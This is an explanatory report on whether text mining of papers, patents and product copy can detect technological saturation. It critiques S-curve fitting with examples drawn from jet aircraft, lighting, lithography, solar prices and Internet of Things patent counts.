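# Can text mining of papers, patents and product copy detect technological saturation?

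## What technological saturation is and what texts can record of it

Technological saturation is the state in which further work and spending barely improve a technology's performance. For several decades, researchers have tried to detect or predict this state from scientific papers, patents, company reports, advertisements and news stories. Many of them use text mining, in which computers find patterns in collections of documents too large for anyone to read. An older name for part of this work is bibliometrics, which *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle* (Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen, 2011) defines broadly as a means of measuring texts and information.

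A manufacturer can waste a plant by building it just before the technology stalls, or lose the market to a rival by dropping a technology that has twenty good years left. Maghsoudi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network*, therefore advise firms to work out where a technology stands in its life cycle (the supposed sequence of emergence, growth, maturity and saturation) before they invest. Saturation matters to governments too. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, has set a goal of net-zero carbon dioxide emissions from aviation by 2050, and according to Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, about one-sixth of the reduction should come from new aircraft types that burn less fuel. If aircraft have little improvement left in them, the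 plan will lose much of that reduction.

Artificial intelligence has made the question more urgent. Investors in data centres, regulators and people who work on AI safety all base their plans on guesses about whether AI systems will keep improving at their present pace, level off or speed up. A sign that appeared a year or two before the pace changed would help all of them.

### Four things that people call saturation

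In the strict sense above, a technology is saturated when its performance is close to the best it can achieve. People also use the word when research activity levels off, so that the yearly number of papers, patents or new products stops growing. They call a market saturated when nearly everyone who wants the product has one and most sales are replacements. More loosely, they call a technology saturated when the public loses interest and stops talking about it. These senses are easy to confuse. Maghsoudi and colleagues, for example, call a technology saturated once its cumulative number of patents passes 90 per cent of a ceiling that they estimate from a fitted curve. They take this as a sign that the technology is nearing its natural limits, though their calculation does not include any measurement of how well a device works.

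Passenger jets show how much the four can differ. The Boeing 707, widely used in the 1960s, cruised at 525 knots. By 2009 airliners were specified to cruise at about 480 to 510 knots, and the aeronautics professor Mark Drela explained why in the MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009). Flying faster burns more fuel per passenger. Modern engines push a larger mass of air backwards at a lower speed than older ones did, and they run most efficiently when the aircraft flies a little slower. A slower aircraft can also have a less sharply swept wing, which is lighter and cheaper. Faster passenger flight was physically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Fuel costs kept airliners from getting faster, as did the sonic boom, which led many countries to ban supersonic flight over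 their land.

The speed of jets levelled off in the 1960s, but their fuel efficiency kept improving. Hameed and Rutherford, of the International Council on Clean Transportation, modelled the fuel that newly delivered jets burn to carry a tonne over a kilometre, and found that the average fell by 43 per cent between 1970 and 2024. So whether the jet has saturated depends on which aspect of its performance one measures.

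Aircraft fuel efficiency has stagnated since 2020, but this is not clearly saturation. Historically, each new generation of aircraft burned about 15 per cent less fuel than the one it replaced. In recent years manufacturers have mostly fitted new engines to existing designs, and Hameed and Rutherford cite an earlier estimate that more all-new designs could raise the yearly improvement from 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Saturation requires gains to dry up while effort continues, but here some of the effort stopped too. A performance curve can be flat whether or not effort continues. Texts carry traces of effort, so they might help to tell the two cases apart.

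Research activity followed a different timeline. *IP and technology trends shaping the future of transportation*, a report from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, which are groups of filings that protect one invention in different countries. Patent families in air transport reached a "preliminary peak" in 2021 and then declined. The count covers a range of "future transport" technologies, including drones, so it is only a rough proxy for airliners. WIPO suspects that the COVID-19 pandemic contributed to the fall, and the dates fit. Offices publish patent applications about 18 months after filing, so those published in 2022 were mostly filed between mid-2020 and mid-2021, when airlines were in deep trouble. If WIPO is right, the dip reflects the industry's finances more than the limits of aircraft.

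The air travel market has not filled up yet. IATA, the airlines' trade association, forecast 2.1 per cent growth in passenger traffic for 2026 in its *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026), even though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had roughly doubled the price of jet fuel. The news agency AFP (2026) reported that 5.1 billion passengers were expected, up from 4.98 billion in 2025. IATA expected growth of only 0.8 per cent in North America, partly because it regards the market there as mature.

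Talk about a technology can fade while the technology is still improving and spreading. Writers in the 1950s and 1960s often said that they lived in the "jet age". Hardly anyone has described the present that way for decades, but most of the jet's gains in fuel economy and most of its passengers came after the phrase faded.

Whether lighting has saturated depends on where one draws the boundary of the technology. The US Congressional Research Service's *Lighting Industry Trends* (2014) reported that more than 4 billion incandescent bulbs were still in use in the United States, that their basic technology had not changed substantially in 125 years, and that they turned less than a tenth of the energy they consumed into light. The limit applied to the glowing filament, while electric lighting as a whole kept improving through light-emitting diodes. Anyone who searches a database of texts draws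 this boundary, knowingly or not, when choosing the search terms.

### Who writes the texts, and when they appear

People write papers, patents and advertisements for different reasons, none of them to help forecasters, and each kind of text reaches the public after a different delay. The delays below are typical, but individual cases vary a good deal.

| Text | Who writes it, and why | When the public sees it |
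|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | Mostly university researchers, for credit and careers | Several months to well over a year after the work, since peer review comes first |
| Preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) | The same researchers, often to show that they were first | Within days of finishing the manuscript |
| Patents | Inventors and companies, through their lawyers, to gain exclusive rights | About 18 months after filing |
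| Company reports | Managers and lawyers, because the law obliges listed companies to inform investors | Weeks to about three months after the end of the quarter or year |
| Product copy (advertisements, catalogues, announcements, product pages) | Sellers, to persuade buyers | On the day of launch, sometimes earlier |
| News | Journalists, to inform and to hold an audience | Hours to days after an event or announcement |

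Järvenpää and colleagues describe known distortions in the sources that forecasters use most. Many inventions are never patented, either because the law does not allow it or because the inventor prefers another form of protection. Some companies patent things they don't intend to make, to keep competitors out of an area, and an upcoming change in the law can cause a surge of filings by firms that had been waiting for better terms. The number of papers on a topic rises when a database adds journals, even if nobody has done more research. News is the least reliable guide to real progress, and Järvenpää and colleagues quote an estimate by Holger Wormer, a professor of science journalism, that at most one in fifty reported scientific breakthroughs is real. Company reports and product copy tend to hide saturation, since few sellers announce that this year's model is hardly better than last year's.

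If the kinds of text about a technology appeared in a fixed order, the kind being published most would show how far the technology had progressed. In 1997 the forecasting researchers Watts and Porter proposed such an order, which Järvenpää and colleagues later set out to test. Watts and Porter matched scientific papers to fundamental research, engineering papers to applied research, patents to development, newspaper items to application, and issues raised in the business and popular press to effects on society. Their scheme rests on what historians call the linear model of innovation, in which ideas start in science and move one way towards the market. Many scholars reject that model because demand, politics and engineering practice also raise problems for scientists to work on.

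Confirming that patenting has levelled off takes longer than the publication delay, because the analyst also needs several years of flat filings. Suppose that filings in some field stop growing in January 2024, and that an analyst wants three flat years to rule out a temporary slowdown. The last filings of 2026 become public in the middle of 2028, about four and a half years after growth stopped. Counts for the most recent months are also always too low, because many applications are still secret, and a chart that ignores this shows every technology in decline. Maghsoudi and colleagues, who collected their patents in October 2025, left that year out of their trend analysis for this reason.

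### The basic tools

The simplest method is to count how many papers or patents on a subject appeared each year, or how often a word occurred. Because the whole literature grows, these counts need to be expressed as a share of the total. If papers on a topic increase by 5 per cent a year in a database that grows by 8 per cent, the topic's share is shrinking.

In a citation network, each patent or paper is a point and each reference is a line to an older point. A document's forward citations, the ones it receives from later documents, give a rough idea of its influence. Centrality measures how much of the flow through the network passes through a given patent, much as one might rank railway stations by the number of routes through them.

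Topic clustering groups documents by subject without a person having to label them first. It usually needs the texts in numerical form, which a language model can provide. Maghsoudi and colleagues used a model trained on a large collection of patents to turn each patent's title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so one can treat them as points in space and measure the distance between them. A standard procedure called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. People still have to name the resulting groups, and a different panel of experts might name them differently.

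Vectors can also track changes in meaning over time. Researchers average the vectors of all the texts from each year and measure how far the average moves from one year to the next, which is called semantic drift. Drift is low when a field's texts keep covering the same subjects in the same way. Some take this as a sign of maturity, though a field's vocabulary can also settle while its products keep improving.

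### What a warning from texts would require

To get from documents to a warning about AI, one has to accept four premises:

1. Performance levels off in a recognisable way.
2. Some feature of texts changes when it does.
3. That feature changes early, and seldom gives false alarms.
4. The written record of AI behaves like those of earlier technologies.

The argument needs all four premises. If performance rises in irregular steps, or levels off on one measure while it climbs on another, as the jet's did, there may be no single event for a text signal to detect. A text feature that changes only after the plateau is obvious is of interest to historians but of little use to decision-makers. A signal that worked for aircraft or lamps, which have slow product cycles and many patents, may fail in a field whose researchers post much of their work as preprints within days. Detecting acceleration requires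 the same four premises, with speeding up in place of levelling off.

"Early warning" also needs a definite meaning. The warning must name an event specific enough for observers to agree on whether it happened, such as "the yearly gain in fuel efficiency will fall below half its average over the previous ten years, and stay there for three years." "Progress will slow" is too vague, because almost any later history can be made to fit it. The lead time is how long before the event the signal appears, counted from the date the texts became public rather than the date of the work they describe. Where performance is easy to measure, a signal from texts must appear before the measurements change. Airliner manufacturers published cruising speeds, for example, so nobody needed to mine patents to learn that airliners had stopped getting faster.

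Two rates describe how reliable the signal is. The hit rate is the share of events that the signal flagged in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event in which the signal went off anyway. Both are needed, because a signal that goes off for every technology has a hit rate of 100 per cent. Even when both rates look good, most alarms can be false if the event is uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 technologies will stop improving within five years, and the signal has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It will flag 8 of the 10 that stall and 18 of the 90 that do not, so 18 of the 26 flagged technologies will be false alarms. That is accurate enough for a company that responds to an alarm by commissioning a closer study, but a company that responds by cancelling the programme will usually be making a mistake.

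## S-curves: whether performance follows them and whether their ceilings can be forecast

The first premise, that performance levels off in a recognisable way, usually rests on the S-curve. In this model, a technology's performance, plotted against time or against the money and labour invested in it, rises slowly at first, climbs steeply once engineers have solved the early problems, and then flattens towards a ceiling. If technologies followed this curve closely, a forecaster would only have to work out how far along it a given technology was.

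### The case for the S-curve

The management consultant Richard Foster popularised S-curves in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He argued that every technology follows its own S-curve, and that established firms fail when they stay on the old curve after a newer technology has overtaken it. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) summarises a plausible mechanism for the theory before testing it. Early progress is slow because engineers need time to master a new technology. Success then attracts researchers and money, and progress speeds up. Eventually the technology runs into limits of size or scale, or firms move their investment to an alternative. The curve flattens in the same way whether a technology has reached its limits or, as may be true of airliners, has only lost some of the effort behind it.

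Foster was thinking of physical limits. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, recounts the argument that sailing ships had a limited top speed because sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, however well they are designed. Henderson grants that the life cycle describes many industries well in hindsight, including cement, cars, disk drives and jet engines.

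However, Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives in the early 1990s also found that S-curves gave firms little help in judging the limits of a drive's components. Components that looked exhausted often went on to improve dramatically. Forecasts within particular firms were self-fulfilling, because managers who believed that a component was near its limit moved money to a competing technology. A component's performance could therefore level off at one company after its funding was cut, while the same component kept improving elsewhere.

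### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

In 2005, marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a test of the S-curve theory on a broader set of cases, the performance histories of 14 technologies in four markets. They found long flat stretches broken by jumps instead of the smooth curves the theory predicted. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets, and again most did not follow an S-curve.

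Gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for almost 20 years while a rival family, arc-discharge lamps, improved every few years and overtook them. Near the end of that plateau, an observer would have had good reason to call gas-discharge lamps saturated, but they then jumped ahead again.

Sood and colleagues built a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW), which treats technological progress as a series of jumps. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by what buyers in that market cared about most, such as lumens per watt for lamps or pixels per square inch for monitors. The model separately predicts the size of a technology's next step and the wait before it. Each prediction combines the technology's own record with the typical record of the other technologies, giving the technology's own record more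 weight as its steps accumulate. A new technology has no record, so the model relies entirely on the others.

They tested SAW against several rival models by withholding the last five years of data for 25 technologies, fitting each model to the earlier years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. An error of 0.20 on their logarithmic scale means that the forecast was off by roughly 22 per cent.

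| Method | Assumed path | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| SAW | Irregular steps | 0.20 |
| No change | Performance stays where it was | 0.24 |
| Logistic | Symmetrical S-curve | 0.27 |
| Gompertz | Lopsided S-curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 |

The second row shows that a forecast of no change over five years was more accurate than a fitted logistic curve. When Sood and colleagues gave the models extra information, such as the year a technology came on the market and how many rivals it faced, SAW's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic model's rose to 0.31. However, Sood and colleagues both designed SAW and ran the comparison, and SAW was best or tied for best on only 10 of the 25 technologies. Five years is also a short test for slow-moving products, which favours a forecast of no change.

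The estimated waits may be more useful to someone looking for saturation than the contest between models. SAW's estimated average wait between improvements was nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps and 15 months for magnetic storage. Five years without improvement were therefore routine for the lamp, but in magnetic storage they would have been very unusual and a good reason to investigate what had gone wrong.

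### A physical limit that moved

Some technologies do seem to have a ceiling that one can calculate from physics, and then no curve-fitting is necessary. Henderson studied the most instructive example, optical lithography. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Smaller patterns make faster chips, and a standard formula in optics gives the smallest feature that a machine can print:

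smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ combines other properties of the lens and the coating. In the late 1970s engineers took k₁ to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. The light then in use had a wavelength of 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which gave a smallest feature of 2.6 microns. Engineers doubted that they could use wavelengths below 0.240 microns, so they calculated the limit as 0.240 ÷ 0.167, or about 1.4 microns. They expected machines that used X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

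The formula was sound, but engineers put in numbers that described the equipment of the day. Nikon and Canon made far larger lenses. Their shallower depth of focus should have made them useless, but chipmakers learned to work with less margin for error and could use apertures as large as 0.50. Better coatings and process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the supposed limit had fallen to about 0.2 microns, and experts expected the industry to reach it within three or four years. Chipmakers later went far below that too, using light of still shorter wavelength. Looking back, Fabian Pease noted that electron beams and X-rays had failed to displace deep ultraviolet light even though they could print finer detail.

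The trade press can suggest that a technology is saturated when it is not. In 1982 *Semiconductor International* ran an article called "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir", and similar headlines were still appearing in 1989. IBM spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. A text-mining program run on that literature would have found experts agreeing that optical lithography was finished, even though it was improving quickly at the time.

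Henderson argues that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians would have seen a neat S-curve ending at the predicted physical limit, and the forecast would have looked correct. Some of the neat curves in the literature may have arisen this way, with investment ending at the predicted limit before anyone could test it. Optical lithography is a single case, though, and Henderson chose it because it had outlasted predictions of its end, so it can't be used to estimate how often calculated limits fail. Henderson does cite other cases from earlier work by James Utterback and Linsu Kim: household iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting all improved markedly once refrigerators, diesel engines and electric light threatened them.

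### Steady exponentials with noise

Other research found a simpler pattern, in which performance rises exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports this pattern in long runs of data collected by Christopher Magee's group at MIT. The data cover 73 performance measures in 28 technological domains, including electric motors and MRI scanners. A domain is a set of artefacts that serve one function using one body of knowledge. The rate of improvement ranges from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year across domains, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), but changes little over time within a domain. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) calls the pattern the generalised Moore's law, because Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about computer chips is the most famous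 example.

Stepwise and exponential improvement are more compatible than they look, because steps that come at irregular times, each some percentage higher than the last, approximate an exponential over a long enough period. In the SAW estimates, magnetic storage took a step of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale about every 1.25 years, or about 32 per cent a year. The two camps disagree about how to forecast the next few years, and a smooth exponential did badly at this. Neither camp has shown that ceilings don't exist. No percentage gain can continue for ever, and an exponential record shows only that improvement had not begun to slow when the data ended.

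Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large the irregularities are, using a product's unit cost rather than its performance. They modeled cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost each year equals its value the year before, plus a constant change and a random shock. A bad year therefore shifts the starting point for every later year, whereas in an ordinary trend model the cost would soon return to the trend line. As a result, errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead.

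They tested the model by making forecasts from every possible past date. For each date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, much as the model predicts, and the trends mostly continued.

The sample is skewed as evidence about saturation, though. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including petrol and refined cane sugar. That was reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but the dropped technologies are where one would look for saturation. Their chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so they cannot show any later slowdown. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some sign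 that real progress fell short of the trend, but few series are long enough to provide much evidence.

Their most useful result for present purposes is a rule of thumb for noise. Faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, and a straight line fits the relation well:

yearly noise ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

Noise here means the standard deviation of the yearly change, so about two years in three fall within that distance of the average. Bad years also tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond's model did not let one year's shock carry over into the next, it understated the squared forecast errors by about half.

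Solar panel prices show how a temporary interruption can look like saturation. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. From 1980 the price fell by about 10 per cent a year on average, but in the early 2000s it strayed far from that trend, and a shortage of refined silicon kept panels expensive for several years. Someone who fitted a levelling-off curve to prices during that period could easily have concluded that solar had reached its limit, but prices then started falling again. Farmer and Lafond treated the episode as normal noise, which widened the range of their forecast but didn't change its direction. They expected prices to keep falling by around 10 per cent a year, with about a 5 per cent chance that a panel in 2030 would cost more than in 2013.

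### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Suppose that a technology does have a ceiling, and that it approaches it along a logistic curve. Call its present performance y and the ceiling K. Without a ceiling, performance would grow at a constant rate r, so that the gain per year would be r × y. The logistic curve assumes that growth slows in proportion to the room left. The share of the ceiling still unused is 1 − y/K, so the gain per year becomes

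dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

On a logistic curve, the absolute yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where performance is half its ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, though very slowly at first.

If r is 30 per cent a year, the technology grows by 28.5 per cent a year at 5 per cent of its ceiling, 24 per cent at 20 per cent of the ceiling, and 15 per cent at half. It takes about five years to go from 5 to 20 per cent of the ceiling, and nearly five more to reach half. To give early warning, a forecaster has to detect the fall in annual growth from 28.5 to 24 per cent.

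If performance is as erratic as cost, the rule of thumb puts the yearly noise for a technology that improves by 30 per cent a year at 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.30, or about 0.25. In an ordinary year, its performance might improve by anything from 5 to 55 per cent. A fall of four or five points is too small to detect among swings of that size.

Very different ceilings therefore fit the same early record. The table compares three technologies that all start with a performance of 1 and have r = 30 per cent, but one has a ceiling of 20, one has a ceiling of 200, and one has no ceiling. The last column shows how far a random walk with this much noise typically deviates from its expected path.

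| Year | Ceiling 20 | Ceiling 200 | No ceiling | Typical wandering, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | by a factor of 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20.1 | by a factor of 2.2 |
| 15 | 16.5 | 62.3 | 90.0 | by a factor of 2.6 |

After five years, the two technologies differ in performance by 15 per cent, although their ceilings differ tenfold. After ten years, the first technology has passed half its ceiling, and ordinary bad luck could still explain the gap between it and the second. The paths separate clearly only later, when the first technology has little left to gain.

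### When even perfect data would not help

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that even better measurement can fail to reveal the ceiling, because nobody knows that the real curve is logistic. S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, differ in how growth slows. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, though only slightly at first. Another equally reasonable S-curve is purely exponential until performance reaches half the ceiling. Up to that point the curve is the same for every possible ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not show which ceiling is correct.

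People who adopt a new product early may differ from those who adopt it later, so early sales may be a poor guide to later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated the same effect with two epidemics. In each, 10 per cent of the population belonged to one group and 90 per cent to another, but the two epidemics had different rates of immunity and different incubation periods. Case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so a forecast made on day 17 should have been the same for both.

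Sandberg and colleagues also tested forecasting under favourable conditions. The true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1, and the forecaster knew its form but had only five slightly noisy points from before the inflection point. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when the forecaster also knew the growth rate in advance. The researchers take this improvement as a sign that knowing the underlying process helps. It probably does, but the test is weak evidence for it. The forecaster began by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. That assumption averages 1, so a method that learned nothing from the data would also have given the correct ceiling.

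In simulations, logistic curves fitted before the true inflection point tend to place that point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They therefore predict that growth is about to slow almost whenever the fit is made. This bias matters for forecasts of both patent counts and AI time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), because analysts fit logistic curves to patent counts and, in 2026, to time horizons as well.

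Forecasters of world oil production made the error for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American output would peak around 1970, which it did, though shale drilling later carried it past that peak. He also expected world output to peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts of an imminent peak, but production kept rising. Oil was a good candidate for the method, since the amount in the ground is finite and the data are plentiful. Forecasters repeated the mistake with COVID-19 in 2020. One journal article published that July put the eventual worldwide total at 14.12 million infections, but the real figure was soon at least ten times as high.

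They advise first against forecasting with S-curves fitted to time series. For people who must, they recommend finding the ceiling from other information, such as the size of the population that a disease could infect. If nothing outside the data fixes the ceiling, they suggest treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound. This holds where the constraint on growth is weak at first and then strengthens. Where one suspects that the constraint is strong early on, the estimate is better read as an upper bound. They offer little help with dating the inflection point, since a fit that places it near the present is no evidence that it has arrived.

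### Modis's defence

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years. He defended the practice where growth comes from something that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource, like a species in a habitat with room for only so many animals. Sales of a new product qualify because the market will fill up. Without these conditions, a good fit over a large part of an S-curve is still some evidence that the curve applies.

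Modis agrees with the critics that fitted curves are biased towards low ceilings. Every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, Modis runs several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually one that favours recent data. Sandberg and colleagues pass this method on to their readers. Modis also insists on realistic error margins. If each data point is uncertain by about 10 per cent and the data cover about half of the fitted curve, the ceiling is uncertain by 20 per cent either way, at 95 per cent confidence. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years, which Modis points out is within that margin.

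That calculation depends on how much of the *fitted* curve the data cover, and logistic fits made too early tend to put the present near the halfway point wherever it really lies. The data then seem to cover half the curve, so the forecaster attaches a margin of 20 per cent to a ceiling that may be wrong by a factor of ten. The margin is trustworthy only if there is already reason to think that the curve is logistic and the inflection point is close.

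Modis's example of Microsoft shows how much S-curve forecasts depend on judgement. One can fit the curve to the company's yearly revenue or to its cumulative revenue, and Modis calls the resulting forecasts "dramatically different". Modis preferred cumulative revenue and thought that Microsoft's niche might be about half full in 2007, which would mean that yearly revenue was near its peak. Microsoft reported revenue of about $51 billion for that financial year and about $282 billion for 2025. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different species, and cloud computing was arguably such a change, but nearly any forecast can be defended if the forecaster can invoke an exception like this afterwards.

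The conditions for logistic growth also fit sales and epidemics better than they fit performance. Customers and infections multiply within a limited population. It is harder to say what multiplies when a lamp gives more light per watt. Performance may well have a ceiling, as efficiency does at 100 per cent, but it lacks the mechanism that makes logistic growth plausible for sales. By Modis's standard, a logistic forecast of performance therefore needs data from well along the curve, when the slowdown is already apparent.

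### How long a real slowdown takes to show

Suppose a technology has long improved by 30 per cent a year, then slows to 15 per cent and stays there. An analyst with yearly data waits until the average of the new years lies two standard errors below the old rate, a common threshold for taking a change seriously. If the yearly noise remains at 25 points, this takes about 11 years. But slower technologies are less erratic, and if the noise shrinks with the rate, as Farmer and Lafond's rule would suggest, it takes three or four. Bad years come in runs, which roughly doubles both figures, so detecting a halving of the improvement rate from yearly data takes about six to twenty years.

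The four and a half years needed to confirm a levelling-off in patent filings seem short by comparison. When a technology's performance is erratic, even a slow signal from texts could arrive before the performance data are clear enough to confirm that progress has levelled off. The same noise makes these signals hard to test on past cases, because judging whether a change in patents or vocabulary came early requires the date on which performance levelled off, and for many past technologies that date is uncertain by several years.

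## Counts of papers and patents

The second premise is that some feature of texts changes when a technology nears its limits. Forecasters have relied longest on the simplest feature, the number of papers and patents. They reason that engineers will publish fewer papers and file fewer patents once they run out of useful improvements, so the count should level off when performance does.

### From a search to a verdict

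Maghsoudi and colleagues counted patents on the Internet of Things, which consists of everyday objects that carry sensors and exchange data over a network. They searched patent titles, abstracts and claims in the free database Lens.org for "Internet of Things" or "IoT" and found 154,227 active patents. The yearly count rose from 79 in 2010 to 2,907 in 2015, peaked at 24,967 in 2021, and then stayed between 17,000 and 22,000 until 2024.

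Next they added the years up, so that the figure for 2015 includes every patent up to the end of 2015, and fitted a logistic curve to this cumulative total:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − a)/b))

Here y(t) is the total in year t, K is the ceiling, a is the year in which the total grows fastest, and b sets how gradual the climb is. A program adjusts K, a and b until the squared gaps between the curve and the data add up to as little as possible. The analyst then divides the latest total by K and reads off the stage:

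| Share of the fitted ceiling | Stage |
|---|---|
| Under 10 per cent | Emergence |
| 10 to 50 per cent | Growth |
| 50 to 90 per cent | Maturity |
| 90 per cent or more | Saturation |

Maghsoudi and colleagues call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They accepted a fit if the curve accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the data. This test is easy to pass because a cumulative total can only rise, and most smooth rising curves will follow it closely.

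They sorted the patents into nine clusters, such as farming, connected vehicles and cybersecurity, and fitted a curve to each. For eight of the nine, the curve reached saturation between 2023 and 2027. Across the whole collection, saturation on that schedule would mean a steep fall in new patents. If the yearly count fell steadily from 22,000 in 2022 to 17,000 in 2024, a logistic curve through the cumulative totals has a ceiling of roughly 170,000 patents and passes 90 per cent of it in 2025. On that curve, only about 4,000 new patents would appear in 2027. By 10 October 2025, the database held 10,721 for that year.

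### Why the ceiling keeps moving

The previous section showed that percentage growth on a logistic curve falls in a straight line as the total rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. Fitting such a line to cumulative counts can suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist, because percentage growth falls even when output is steady, as each year's patents are added to a larger total. If a field produces exactly 1,000 patents every year, growth is 20 per cent a year when the total is 5,000 and 10 per cent when it is 10,000. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 15,000, so an analyst would conclude that this is the ceiling even though the field never slows down.

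The table repeats the calculation every five years, each time using the current growth rate and the one from five years before.

| Patents so far | Yearly growth | Estimated ceiling | Share of ceiling | Predicted wait until saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 15,000 | 67 per cent | 5 years |
| 15,000 | 6.7 per cent | 25,000 | 60 per cent | 11 years |
| 20,000 | 5 per cent | 35,000 | 57 per cent | 16 years |

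An analyst who made only the first forecast would report a mature field five years from saturation. A new forecast made five years later would put saturation eleven years away. Real studies fit the curve to every year's data instead of two points, but a steady yearly count still tends to look like growth approaching a ceiling.

Fitting the curve to yearly counts gives a different result for the same field. A count that stays at 1,000 a year has reached its ceiling, so the field is at 100 per cent and is classed as saturated. This report calls this activity saturation, which is at least a correct description of the filings. The choice between yearly and cumulative figures also led to the two very different forecasts for Microsoft that Modis described.

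Some analysts set the upper limit of an S-curve by hand before fitting it. *Bibliometric data and actual development in technology life cycles* (2014) fits two kinds of S-curve to the literature on white light-emitting diodes and flash memory, using several databases, and finds that the chosen limit drastically affects the extrapolation. Few published forecasts discuss this choice.

### What belongs to the field

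The results depend a good deal on the search terms chosen before any curve is fitted. Maghsoudi and colleagues date the term "Internet of Things" to 1999, yet their data begin in 1969, so some of the early patents probably use the letters IoT for something else. Terms also go out of fashion. A company that once described its thermostat as an IoT device may now call it a smart-home device or an AI device, and its next patent would not appear in the search.

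This may partly explain why eight clusters as different as irrigation and authentication seem to saturate within four years of each other. Maghsoudi and colleagues attribute the coincidence to common standards, platform consolidation and the pandemic's push to digital technology. But all nine clusters came from one search, so if inventors simply used the search phrase less, all nine curves would bend together.

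The choice of search fields and databases can change a count by a factor of fifty. Järvenpää and colleagues found 11 US patents with "laser cladding" (using a laser to coat metal with another material) in the title. Dubourg and Archambeault had found 580 patent records by searching beyond titles and adding European and Japanese databases. In the title search, patenting seems to rise after 1996 and level off a few years later, but that plateau consists of a handful of documents. Abbreviations can also produce false matches, as when a search for blue LEDs returned headlines that used "led" as the past tense of "lead", which had to be removed by hand.

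*Der Patentlebenszyklus*, a German paper on the patent life cycle of heart pacemakers, treats drawing the boundary of a field as the main practical difficulty of the approach. In *Automated Identification of Emerging Technologies*, Dolamic, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues tried to do without search terms. Their software linked the wording of abstracts from about 6.6 million US patents and 1.4 million preprints to Wikipedia articles, and they counted each technology's mentions as a share of all mentions. An expert still had to choose 1,356 technology categories from 7,876 candidates.

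Their scoring system is designed to find emerging technologies and barely detects saturation. A technology whose mentions grow exponentially gets 1 point for the shape of its curve, while one whose mentions rise and then fall in a bell shape gets at most 0.05. They checked the results against lists from market research firms. Most high-scoring technologies were on the lists, but many listed technologies scored badly. This check measures agreement with the firms, which may be wrong about what is emerging.

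### Better indicators than the total

Several researchers have tried to replace the total with something more informative. If the properties of individual patents change as a technology ages, an analyst could judge its stage from a sample, without finding every patent in the field. Candidate properties include the number of earlier documents a patent cites and the number of claims it makes. In *Patent indicators of the evolution of technology life cycles*, Haupt, Kloyer and Lange (2006) looked for such properties in pacemaker patents, because the technology was old enough to have a known history. They identified several suitable indices and published a journal version in 2007.

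The result is encouraging for anyone who has to place a technology in its life cycle without a complete survey, but it comes from a single technology, so it cannot show how often the same indices would be wrong for others. *Der Patentlebenszyklus* defines the life cycle as the number of patent applications or grants over time. If the stages are based on such counts, an index that matches them predicts the trend in another count, which doesn't establish whether pacemakers were still improving.

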